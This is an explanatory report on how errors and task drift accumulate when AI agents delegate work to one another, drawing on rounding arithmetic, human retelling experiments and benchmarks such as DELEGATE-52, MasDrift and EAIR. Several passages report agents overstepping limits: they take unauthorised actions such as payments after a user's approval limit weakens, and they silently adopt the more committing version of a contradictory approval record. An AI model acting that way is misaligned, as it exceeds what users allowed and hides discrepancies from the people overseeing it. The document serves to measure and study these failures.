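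Engineers use stochastic rounding where errors would otherwise build up. *Implementation of a Low-Cost Navigation System Using Data Fusion* uses it because the accumulated rounding error then behaves like a random walk, and its expected size grows with the square root of time. Developers training language models apply it to gradients, which determine how to adjust the model's parameters. They use ordinary rounding when the model computes its output, because the extra scatter does more harm there than the bias.

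### Retold stories and relayed orders

Research on human chains began with words and pictures, and nobody had a number line for measuring changes in them as they did for rounding errors. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett describes a method he called serial reproduction. One person read a text twice and, after 15 to 30 minutes, wrote it down from memory. The next person did the same with that version, and so on along the chain.

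One of his texts was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story. Two young men meet a war party, and one refuses to join because his relatives don't know where he is. The other goes along, is wounded but feels no pain, and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He returns home and dies at sunrise, when something black comes out of his mouth. By the tenth version in one chain, the ghosts appeared only in the title, the man died of his wound, and his friend stayed behind because he had an old mother to support.

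Bartlett also used other stories, prose passages and drawings. The texts usually became shorter and more conventional, as people dropped names and odd details or replaced them with familiar ones. Different people made similar changes, so much of the error was bias. But Bartlett printed and described individual chains rather than measuring many on a common scale, so his results can't show whether the change grew in proportion to depth.

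Gordon Allport and Leo Postman came closer to measuring a growth curve in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). They had people pass a description of a picture from one person to the next and counted the details that survived. About 70% disappeared over five or six retellings. The loss was steepest near the start rather than linear, perhaps because the descriptions soon became short enough to remember.

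Donald Campbell, also a psychologist, brought such findings together in *Systematic Error on the Part of Human Links in Communication Systems* (1958). He wanted to separate systematic error from the random noise that information theory mainly dealt with at the time. The distinction matters because repeating a message helps against random errors but not against a distortion that every copy shares.

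In Campbell's account, people shorten messages and drop details, especially from the middle. They fill gaps, tidy up irregularities and exaggerate some contrasts, yet move extreme judgments towards the average. They also bias messages towards what they have heard before, what they expect, what they believe and what they think the receiver wants to hear. Campbell gives the direction of these errors but not their size per link, so the account can't provide a value for μ or a crossover depth.

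For *Empirical Analysis of Systematic Communication Errors* (1981), Born, a captain in the US Marine Corps, drew a random sample of over 150 after-action reports on Marine operations in Vietnam and searched the failed operations for recurring communication errors. Errors can recur without being biased. Radio operators might often garble map coordinates, for example, but in a different direction each time. Failed operations alone also can't show how often the same errors occurred in successful ones. And since the reports summarise whole operations, they are a poor basis for measuring how an order changed from one link to the next.

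### From numbers to instructions

The arithmetic of rounding applies most directly to the numerical parts of a task, such as a budget, a deadline or a stated probability. If every agent adds a 5% safety margin to a cost estimate, the margins accumulate because each agent starts from the previous agent's figure, just as the Vancouver computer started from the last truncated index. A similar remedy is to show each agent the original estimate, so that it doesn't have to build on the inflated one.

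After four updates, truncation had lowered the Vancouver index by about 0.002 points, too little for anyone to notice. A bias that small becomes serious only over hundreds of thousands of steps, and no delegation chain is that long.

The bias of truncation also follows from the rule itself, so Floyd could estimate it with a line of arithmetic. A language model has no such written rule, so researchers have to estimate its bias from samples, and that bias may change with the model, the instructions and the type of task.

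Stochastic rounding works because every number that needs rounding has one neighbour above it and one below, so a sum that is slightly too low can recover when a later rounding goes up. Many changes of meaning have no opposite error that could balance them. One example is the drift from "fast checkout" to the narrower goal of "fast discount module". Another is the loss of the ghosts from Bartlett's story, since someone who reads a version without them has no reason to put them back.

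Human chains are closer to delegation in this respect, but Bartlett's participants wrote from memory, whereas an agent has the brief in front of it while it writes the next one. Forgetting therefore explains much less of what agents lose. Shortening still matters, because a manager summarises the task on purpose.

Campbell's list also includes a tendency to move extreme judgments towards the average, which the simplest growth law can't describe. People with this tendency would lower a 95% probability and raise a 5% one. Like the persistent offsets of the two companies, these shifts may cancel on average but not within any one chain. They should shrink with every step as the judgment approaches the average, whereas truncation takes about as much from an index of 500 as from one of 1,000.

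## When bias levels off and when noise fails to cancel

The simple growth laws can fail in two ways. Bias levels off if the push in one direction weakens as the task shifts, as with Campbell's extreme judgments that drift towards the average. Random errors accumulate much as bias does if they can't cancel, even though they have no preferred direction.

### A pull towards a default

Suppose a model tends to write briefs of about 20 lines, and an owner gives it one of 10 lines. Each agent that restates the brief closes a tenth of the gap between the length it received and 20 lines. On average, the first agent adds one line, the second adds 0.9 lines, and later agents add less and less. A brief of 30 lines would also shrink towards 20. Twenty lines is this model's default length, which repeated rewriting approaches from any starting length.

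If *x*(*n*) is the deviation from the original after *n* layers, the rule is

*x*(*n* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*n*) + μ + noise

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. In the example *a* is 0.9, and μ, the push on a brief that hasn't moved yet, is 1 line. The average deviation stops changing when *x* = *ax* + μ, which happens at a distance of

*D* = μ/(1 − *a*)

or 10 lines. On the way there, the average deviation after *n* layers is *D*(1 − *a*ⁿ). With *a* = 1 there is no pull, and the rule turns back into the plain sum behind the simple growth laws.

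The pull also limits noise. A random error shrinks by the factor *a* at every later layer, so old errors count for less than recent ones. The variance is σ²(1 + *a*² + *a*⁴ + …), which approaches σ²/(1 − *a*²), so the standard deviation levels off at σ/√(1 − *a*²), or 2.3σ in the example.

| Layers | Bias without a pull | Bias with a pull | Noise without a pull | Noise with a pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
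| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1σ | 1σ |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 2.2σ | 1.9σ |
| 20 | 20 | 8.8 | 4.5σ | 2.3σ |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10σ | 2.3σ |

Since both errors level off, bias may never become the larger one. It does so only if μ/(1 − *a*) is greater than σ/√(1 − *a*²), which simplifies to

μ/σ > √((1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*))

For *a* = 0.9, the threshold ratio of bias to noise is about 0.23. A model whose bias is a fifth of its noise never reaches the crossover with this pull, although it would at 25 layers under the simple laws. If the bias is a quarter of the noise, the pull delays the crossover from 16 layers to about 23. A pull always delays or prevents the crossover, so σ²/μ² is the earliest depth at which it can happen.

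After the bias levels off, the task still differs from what the owner wrote. After 20 layers the 10-line brief has grown to about 19 lines, and further handoffs will keep it near 20. Another owner's 30-line brief has shrunk to about 21. The two briefs started 20 lines apart and are now 2.4 lines apart, so the length of the final brief depends far more on the model than on either owner. A researcher who averaged the two chains would find no bias, because one brief grew by as much as the other shrank.

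In a short chain, the pull may hardly matter if it is weak. With *a* = 0.9, the deviation after four layers is 3.4 lines, compared with 4 under linear growth. With *a* = 0.5, it is 1.9 lines, so a designer would need to know the strength of the pull even in a chain this short.

### Where repeated rewriting settles

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for such defaults by passing texts along chains of language models for 50 generations. Every agent in a chain had the same instruction, which was either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. The 20 human-written starting texts varied widely in toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. The researchers tested six models and ran each combination of model, task and text five times.

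To find a default, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial one:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is 0, every chain ends at the same value on average, whatever the starting text, while if *s* is 1, the differences between the starting texts remain in full. The default, which the paper calls an attractor, is the value the line maps to itself, *I*/(1 − *s*), and its strength is 1 − *s*. For briefs measured in lines, an intercept *I* of 15 and a slope *s* of 0.25 would put the default at 20 lines, with a strength of 0.75.

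This strength describes the combined effect of 50 handoffs. If every handoff has the same effect, *s* equals *a*⁵⁰, and a strength of 0.5 means that each agent closes only 1.4% of the gap. Four agents would then close about 5% of it. A default that is obvious after 50 generations can therefore be almost undetectable in the shorter chains that current products allow.

Every combination of model, task and property had a default by this definition. Toxicity had the strongest pull and quickly fell to nearly zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. The pull was weakest when agents had to preserve the meaning and strongest when they continued the text. Delegation involves both kinds of work, since a manager should preserve the owner's limits but has to write new instructions for each part of the job. On this evidence, the new instructions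 would drift towards the model's defaults faster than the limits would.

A test of one handoff can rank models wrongly. When told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic output than Llama 3 8B in the first generation, but by the ninth generation Llama's output was much less toxic. One handoff shows only the initial change, which depends on both the level the model's output tends toward and how strongly it moves toward that level.

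Adding randomness also affected the pull, not just the noise. Perez and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 3 8B, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the pull became stronger in the two more constrained tasks. They suggest that a higher temperature loosens the constraints on what the model can write.

The method has limits. A straight line allows only one default per property, but the positivity of texts from both Llama 3 models split into two groups. Toxicity can't fall below zero, so it would have had to level off there anyway. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured strengths are a poor guide to those of current models.

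*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations with language models, criticises telephone-game studies, including this one, because their agents only paraphrase and have no memory in which to absorb what they hear. This is a serious objection to using the results as evidence about people, but it matters less for delegation, where a subagent usually does start with only a text. The audit also reran a different telephone game, with 15 agents. Without the original instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible", similarity to the starting message fell faster, and the decline was statistically indistinguishable from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible.

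A default can be a pair of texts that the model alternates between. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), eight models paraphrased English sentences for 15 rounds, and each version came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In one example, a human writer says that the filibuster prevents "51 senators from steamrolling the opposition". GPT-4o mini's seventh and ninth versions both call it a safeguard against a majority "dominating the minority", while the eighth calls it a protection against "overpowering the minority". The more vivid "steamrolling" doesn't return in any of these three versions.

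The researchers scored the cycles by the average share of the text that matched the version two rounds earlier. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.86. The cycles persisted when the researchers switched randomly between four prompts and when they alternated four models, two from OpenAI, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. Mixing models may therefore not remove a default that they share. However, the researchers generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one, which makes settling into a pattern more likely. They also measured differences in wording, and models with stronger cycles tended to preserve the meaning better, so fixed wording does not prove that the task has changed.

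### Convergence to what the readers expect

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts a theorem that gives one reason to expect defaults. In 2007, the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish considered a chain in which each learner sees examples from the previous learner, infers the rule behind them and produces examples for the next. They proved that if the learners follow Bayes' rule, the chain converges to their prior, which is what they believed before they saw any examples.

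*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) explains the result by comparing the chain to Gibbs sampling, a statistical technique. Each learner picks a rule at random, with probabilities that reflect both the examples and the prior, then uses it to generate random examples. After many repetitions of these two steps, each rule appears as often as its prior probability implies, and the influence of the first examples fades.

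When the rule is a single number and all the uncertainties follow bell curves, the theorem reduces to the recurrence above. Suppose the owner's brief is for a "small" repair. An agent estimates how many lines of code it may change by giving 90% of the weight to the wording and 10% to the size of repair that such briefs usually mean. If every agent passes on its estimate in equally vague words, *a* is 0.9 and the usual size is the default. If the owner had written "at most 50 lines", an agent would have little reason to rely on its expectations, and *a* would be close to 1. Vague instructions should therefore drift towards the default faster than precise ones.

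Experiments with people support the theorem. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, each participant learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers, and the chains converged on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relation they started with. Later work found similar behaviour in learners that don't use Bayes' rule.

It is less clear how well the theorem describes language models. The proof requires all learners to share the same prior and to choose between rules at random, so it doesn't cover a model that always picks the most probable reading. Perez and colleagues don't assume that models have priors, and define a default only by where the chains settle. Unlike the learners in the theorem, an agent can also copy the original instruction word for word, which keeps the copied part from drifting.

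### Levelling off within one conversation

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off in conversations too. In one test, models had to follow fixed rules on format and tone while a user made increasingly conflicting requests. In another, the same models played customers with a goal. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The difference fluctuated around a stable level over eight to ten turns instead of growing.

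To estimate that level, they fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next. The line sloped downwards, so a large difference usually shrank at the next turn, and they interpret this as a restoring force. But the line also slopes downwards, with a slope of −1, when nothing carries over between turns, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. Without reminders, the slopes for two of the three models in the fit were −0.96 and −1.05, which correspond to an *a* of about zero in the recurrence. These conversations therefore give little evidence of drift that accumulates and then meets resistance, and are more consistent with a roughly constant difference between two models.

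The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a slope of −1.43. With reminders of its goal, the slope became −2.44 and the estimated stable level fell from 20.4 to 17.6. Taken literally, a slope of −2.44 would mean swings that grow at every turn. The paper describes a consistent downward shift under reminders, but its estimate of the stable level for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

The model in a conversation also still has the original goal in its context, unlike a subagent that receives only a prompt. Stability over ten turns is therefore weak evidence of stability over ten handoffs.

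### Losses that later errors don't repair

Suppose a brief contains 20 conditions, and each agent has a 5% chance of overlooking each remaining condition. The agents are equally likely to drop any kind of condition, so their omissions show no pattern. Yet the first agent loses one condition on average, and after four layers an average of 3.7 are missing. Random errors in the other direction don't cancel these losses, because a condition that an agent adds by mistake will hardly ever be one that went missing.

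The expected share lost follows the formula that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies to lost intent. In this retention formula, ε is the chance of losing a condition at one handoff, here 5%:

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

While losses are small, the total loss is close to *n*ε, so it grows in proportion to depth, as bias does. Later it grows more slowly because fewer conditions remain to be lost. Measured by the number of surviving conditions, the loss is a bias, since that number can only fall. But it can occur without any consistent habit regarding the content, so a researcher who looks only for such habits could miss it.

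*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how chains of recent models lose and recover facts. The agents played 56 small text games whose rules they had to discover. Each of eight agents played once and left the next one a note of up to 300 characters. Each game had a list of five to eight facts that a good note should contain, and a separate model checked which facts the notes stated correctly.

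| | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A correct fact is still correct in the next note | 89% | 87% |
| A missing fact appears in the next note | 14% | 15% |
| A wrong fact is right in the next note | 16% | 20% |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of correct facts rose to about 50% by the fifth note and stayed there. A simple calculation that ignores wrong facts gives a similar level, 56%, at which losing 11% of the correct facts balances gaining 14% of the missing ones. The same calculation gives 54% for GPT-6 Astra, whose notes also reached 50%.

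Agents can recover lost rules because each one plays the game and can discover a rule that the previous note left out. A subagent in the online shop has no comparable way to discover that the owner wants to approve changes to payment code. If agents lost conditions like this at GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of 11% per handoff and never recovered them, 37% would be gone after four handoffs and 69% after ten. The true rate may well be lower for a brief with no length limit.

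The loss came mainly from agents summarising earlier summaries. Liu tested this on the ten games with the largest gap between the chain and a single agent that remembered all eight rounds. When the writer of each note could also read the full record of earlier rounds, the chain closed 70% of the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, even though the notes did not get longer. It closed only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model.

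Wrong statements can also become harder to correct as they pass from one agent to the next. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false statements in the first stage of a financial analysis that passed through four agents. A false figure entered a calculation, then prose, then an approved conclusion. The probability that an error escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. When checking tools ran at the handoffs, 16.2% of errors survived, compared with 58.4% when the same tools ran only at the end.

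A condition can stay in the brief and still lose its force, as when the security approval became a formality. Sun and colleagues found that software permissions could stop an agent from taking the forbidden action, but the weakened wording remained in the record. Restoring the original requirement improved both the record and the next agent's response. That repair required access to the earlier judgment, and random variation in wording can't supply it.

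### Documents after twenty edits

The largest test of accumulated loss is DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of repeated document editing presented in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). It uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The editing tasks come in pairs, with the second undoing the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in order of date. A perfect model would return the original ledger.

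Each edit starts a new session, in which the model receives the current files, some irrelevant documents and the instruction. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, a program scores how closely the result matches the original. It has separate rules for each field. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't.

All 19 models damaged the documents, losing an average of 50% by the end. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had lost 3.2 points out of 100 after two interactions and 19.1 after 20. The loss would have reached 32 points if it had grown in proportion to the number of interactions, and 10.1 if it had grown with the square root of that number. The table compares the final losses of five models with what each growth law predicts from the loss after two interactions.

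| | Loss after 2 | Loss after 20 | Linear growth | Square-root growth | Retention formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 | 19.1 | 32 | 10.1 | 27.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.8 | 26.9 | 58 | 18.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 28.5 | 57 | 18.0 | 44.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.9 | 35.9 | 89 | 28.1 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 51.7 | 85 | 26.9 | 58.9 |

The actual losses fall between the linear and square-root predictions. They are also smaller than those predicted by the retention formula, which assumes that every round trip destroys the same share of what remains. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 had almost the same score after two interactions but were nearly 16 points apart after 20, so no single growth law could have predicted both results from the early scores.

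Average scores fall smoothly, but individual documents tend to deteriorate in sudden drops. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage came from round trips in which a document lost at least ten points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had such a loss in the first round trip, and 38.1% had had one by the tenth. If every round trip had carried the same independent risk of 6.5%, the figure would have been 49%. The gap could arise because the documents a model handles badly fail early, leaving mostly ones it handles well.

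The similarity score measures the size of a change but not its direction, so losses that lie between the two curves are not necessarily part bias and part noise. A recipe loses points whether its butter goes from 200 g to 150 g or to 250 g, so the average score falls even if the average amount of butter stays the same. The shape of the curve alone doesn't distinguish bias from noise either. If a score falls with the square of the deviation, pure noise makes it fall in a straight line, while a steady loss must eventually slow down because a document can't lose more than all of its content.

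Laban and colleagues extended some runs to 100 interactions, and GPT-5.4's loss grew from 27.1 points after 20 interactions to 41.3 after 100. That is a factor of 1.5, less than the 2.2 that square-root growth would give, although the loss never stopped growing. Such slow growth can't establish that the errors are noise. Researchers would have to record the direction of each error, for instance by checking whether the amounts in a ledger come out too high or too low over many runs.

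The researchers separated missing content from altered content. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. An altered number could in principle drift back towards the correct value by chance, but a missing entry is much less likely to return.

DELEGATE-52 also differs from a delegation chain in that every model receives a fresh and correct instruction, so errors accumulate only in the document. The benchmark therefore measures how well content is preserved through repeated work, but not how agents change the task. In a chain where agents both reword the task and edit the product, both kinds of error could add up.

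The results depend strongly on the material. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models returned the files practically intact. With GPT-5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) still scored 91.4 after 20 interactions, while those of about 10,000 tokens fell to 59.9. Basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code made the four models tested with them slightly worse. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools.

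The newest OpenAI model in the test came out in March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. *WordEval* (2026), a benchmark for editing Word documents, gives some idea of their progress. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1% of its cases, while three human participants averaged 82.8%. It passed 87.5% of single edits and 84.4% of requests that combined several. If requests combined two edits, and each edit failed independently at the single-edit rate, about 77% of those requests would pass. However, the combined requests may have contained easier edits. The other seven systems passed between 44.5% and 66.7% of all cases, and every system did worse on combined requests. *WordEval* doesn't return the edited document to the model for another round, so it doesn't measure how quickly errors accumulate with Opus 5.

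## Measuring bias and noise in language models

To separate bias from noise, a researcher needs signed deviations from repeated runs on many tasks, at more than one depth.

### One handoff on many tasks

The researcher first chooses a signed scale and a scoring method that stays the same throughout. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models change certainty when they rewrite text, uses a scale from −2 (the source is more certain) to +2 (the rewritten version is more certain). This scale shows direction clearly but is less useful for measuring growth, because a deviation already scored at +2 can't score any higher if it grows. A scale for long chains therefore needs a wider range in both directions.

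The next step is to run the same handoff several times on each of many tasks. Suppose a model restates four requests three times each, and readers score the change in certainty in percentage points:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the checkout | +12 | +12 | +9 | +11 |
| Summarise complaints | +3 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Forecast sales | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Compare suppliers | +5 | +5 | +2 | +4 |

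The average of all twelve deviations, +4 points, is the estimate of μ. The estimate of σ comes from the differences between runs of the same task. In each row, the squared distances from the row's average add up to 6. Dividing by 2 gives a variance of 3, so σ is about 1.7 points. (The divisor is one fewer than the number of runs because the average comes from the same runs.)

The four task averages have a variance of 26. Noise accounts for 1 of this, since averaging three runs reduces its variance from 3 to 1. The other 25 comes from task-specific shifts with a standard deviation of 5 points.

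The model's results are steady when a task is repeated, but its bias remains uncertain. The standard error of the average, which is how much it would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another, is √(26/4), or 2.5 points. An average of +4 is therefore only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Running each task a hundred times would hardly help. Using the twelve runs on twelve different tasks would reduce the standard error to 1.5, but the researcher could then no longer tell task-specific shifts from noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which examines benchmarks that use a language model as the judge, runs each item three times for this reason.

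Prompts and models cause the same difficulty. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate second-language learners, points out that a shift tied to one prompt and one model is the same in every run. Agreement between runs therefore supports conclusions only about that prompt and model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that more items and runs don't remove the effect of the scoring method. If the judge is a language model that scores polished prose as more certain, every rewritten brief will seem to have gained certainty. Human readers could check a sample of the scores for this error.

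### Adding layers

A shift tied to one task may not be a persistent offset. An odd phrase in the owner's message could mislead the first agent, but if that agent left the phrase out of its brief, later agents wouldn't repeat the error. So to measure the shift each layer adds, the researcher has to let the chain continue, score the task after every layer and subtract each score from the next.

With a constant bias, the average shift is the same at every layer. A persistent offset also makes the shifts within one chain resemble each other, so if the first agent adds more than average, the third probably does too. When every layer adds μ + *b* + *e*, the covariance of two layers' shifts (the average product of their distances from μ) equals τ², because the shifts share only *b*. Comparing the first layer with the third is safer than comparing it with the second, because if readers score the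 first agent's brief too high, the first shift looks too large and the second too small, which can hide an offset.

The total deviation after *n* layers provides another check:

| What accumulates | Average deviation divided by *n* | Variance over all chains divided by *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias and fresh noise | Stays at μ | Stays at σ² |
| The same with a persistent offset | Stays at μ | Rises by τ² with every layer |
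| Bias and noise with a pull towards a default | Falls | Eventually falls |

### How many chains it takes to detect a bias

Suppose the researcher runs *N* chains of *n* layers, each on a different task, and τ is negligible. The average deviation should be *n*μ. A single chain has a random spread of σ√*n*, so the average over *N* chains has a standard error of σ√*n*/√*N*. For the average to lie *z* standard errors from zero, the researcher needs

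*N* = *z*²σ²/(*n*μ²)

Detecting a bias of μ = 0.2σ at *z* = 2 takes 100 chains of one layer or 4 chains of 25 layers. Both designs use 100 handoffs, which is *z*² times the crossover depth of 25. The same relation holds for any bias, so a bias that takes more handoffs to detect also takes more layers to match the noise. A bias of 0.05σ takes 1,600 handoffs to detect and 400 layers to match the noise.

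A persistent offset changes the calculation, because its effect grows with depth as fast as the bias does. The formula becomes

*N* = *z*²(τ²/μ² + σ²/(*n*μ²))

Longer chains reduce only the second term. With μ = 0.2σ and *z* = 2, the researcher needs this many chains:

| Persistent offset | 1 layer | 4 layers | 25 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| τ = 0.2σ | 104 | 29 | 8 |
| τ = 0.5σ | 125 | 50 | 29 |

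These numbers are minimums. At *z* = 2, about half of all such experiments would, by chance, give a result below two standard errors. To detect the bias four times out of five, the researcher needs about twice as many chains. Four chains also give only a rough estimate of the spread, and detecting a bias that levels off before layer 25 would take more chains than the formula predicts.

### When a habit counts as a consistent bias

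A language model's habit is a consistent bias if it shifts the output in the same direction over repeated runs, on different tasks and at successive layers of delegation. Repeating the runs rules out chance. Testing different tasks rules out a shift that goes up for some requests and down for others. Testing successive layers rules out a change that happens only once, as when one agent turns prose into a numbered list and later agents leave the list alone.

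Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, came close to this procedure, but with relayed messages instead of delegated work. They wrote ten short texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners in tones from very hedged to extremely assertive, and sent each text through 100 chains of 100 steps. Each agent was a fresh instance of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash that saw only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. The researchers scored assertiveness from 0 to 10 at every tenth step.

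By the end, the four most hedged texts had gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points, and the five most assertive had lost between 1.3 and 2.6. With 100 runs per text, noise can't explain these changes, so the habit passes the test over repeats, but it fails the test over tasks because its direction depends on the starting text. The model pulls texts towards a default level of certainty, which would have looked like a consistent push upwards if the experiment had used only hedged texts. The first score after the start came at step 10, so the data don't show how the change builds up over the first four layers, the depth that current products allow.

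If different models shift texts in the same direction when rewriting them, chains that mix those models are biased too. If one model adds 5 points of certainty and another removes 5, a chain that alternates between them has no bias from this source, although a chain of either model alone does. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares seven models' scores of the same texts and splits the variation into differences between texts, systematic differences between models, and a remainder specific to each pairing of model and text. Researchers could split the shifts that several models introduce when rewriting texts in the same way, and check whether the average shift is larger than the differences between models.

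### Measurements at several depths

Nobody appears to have published measurements of signed deviations at each layer of real delegated work. The closest studies use simulated workplaces and count errors instead of measuring their direction.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, gave AI systems 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions, such as making a payment, for later approval. Supervisor agents divided the work and passed it down through one, two or three levels to agents with tools. These are the averages for five models:

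| Levels | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks in which the limit became weaker or disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 12.9% |

Unauthorised actions rise by almost the same amount with each level, but the second column shows no such trend. Even with three levels, 71.9% of the losses happened at the first handoff, which suggests that the rise doesn't come from every supervisor loosening the limit a little. Xu and colleagues conclude that deeper hierarchies don't lose the limit more often but give more agents the chance to act on the loss. The number of handoffs and the agents' exposure to tools also grew with depth, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

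Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, followed one sales request through eight documents. A finance manager says that he personally leans towards granting a discount, but the pricing committee hasn't approved it. Agents built on ten different models then write summaries, update the customer database, forecast sales and email the customer. The table gives the share of documents that misstated each property, over up to 150 runs:

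| | Summary | Database | Forecast | Email draft | Final email | Second summary | Second database entry | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of certainty | 94% | 55% | 55% | 37% | 36% | 61% | 33% | 36% |
| Whether the committee had decided | 2% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 25% | 40% | 32% | 36% |
| Scope of the request | 0% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The manager's hedge disappeared from the message almost at once, while errors about the decision became more common and the scope hardly changed. Agents also consult earlier records, so the workflow isn't a simple chain. This may be why some error rates fall.

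One result in the study does show the direction of a bias. In 50 runs, the database and the summary contradicted each other about the state of the approval, and an agent had to combine them. The agent adopted the version that committed the company further in 41 runs and never pointed out the contradiction. If agents had no preference, they would have chosen that version in about 25 runs, with a standard error of 3.5, so the result is 4.5 standard errors above what chance would predict. It holds over repeated runs pooled from several models, but it comes from one kind of request and one point in the workflow.

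In Sun and colleagues' condition with several handoffs, 97.2% of the approval requirements were no longer binding by the end, but a single model response simulated every stage. A related comparison changed the framing and the message format along with the number of handoffs. Neither result therefore shows how the loss grows as handoffs are added.

### The strongest case that noise matters more

Without measurements at different depths of delegation, the best evidence on the relative size of bias and noise comes from agents that work alone, and it suggests that noise is larger. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge questions, 500 software repairs and questions about AI safety, such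 as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

For each exam question, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers with each. To check that their minimum of 30 samples per question was enough, they drew repeatedly from a set of 100 samples. The averages over all questions stabilized at around 30 samples, but the values for a single question may not.

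The software repairs are the simplest example of the decomposition. Each repair has to pass a set of automatic tests. If the code passes a test in a share *p* of the runs, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). A test that the code never passes contributes only bias. If the code passes in half of the runs, half of the error is variance. For the exam questions, the researchers used a related formula based on the probabilities that a model assigns to the answers.

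The variance share rose with length in every setting. Errors were less consistent on questions that led to longer reasoning on average, and on software repairs that took more actions. To hold the question constant, the researchers also split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs had a clearly higher variance share but similar accuracy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much weaker, opposite effect, slightly reducing the share for every model except Sonnet 4.

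The effect of model size, by contrast, depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose, though the results were widely scattered. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. They suggest that a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably.

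Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. The second part was negligible in their study because the tasks had clear right answers. They expect it to dominate when the objective is badly specified, because better models reduce the other errors but not this one. In their revised summary, they repeat that the pursuit of badly chosen goals remains a problem. For example, if training rewarded confident prose, overstated claims would belong to the second part, and a more capable model might well produce them more reliably.

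### Objections and replies

Critics objected that a variance share doesn't measure how large the errors are. If code fails a test in one run out of ten, variance makes up 90% of the error, but if it fails in nine runs out of ten, variance makes up only 10%. A model that hardly ever fails can therefore look very incoherent, while one that always gives the same wrong answer looks perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor, accepted the example of the model with one fixed answer. He replied that the study is about what failures look like when they occur, and that developers already work on making them rarer. The paper also plots absolute bias and variance for the science questions. Both rise with the length of reasoning, and variance rises more steeply, so shrinking bias doesn't explain the increase in variance's share.

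Length is also hard to separate from difficulty, since models reason longer about harder questions. One critic considered the main result trivial, arguing that harder tasks lead to more mistakes and that mistakes are variance. But a mistake that a model makes in every run is bias, and on a single software test, failing more often lowers variance's share of the error.

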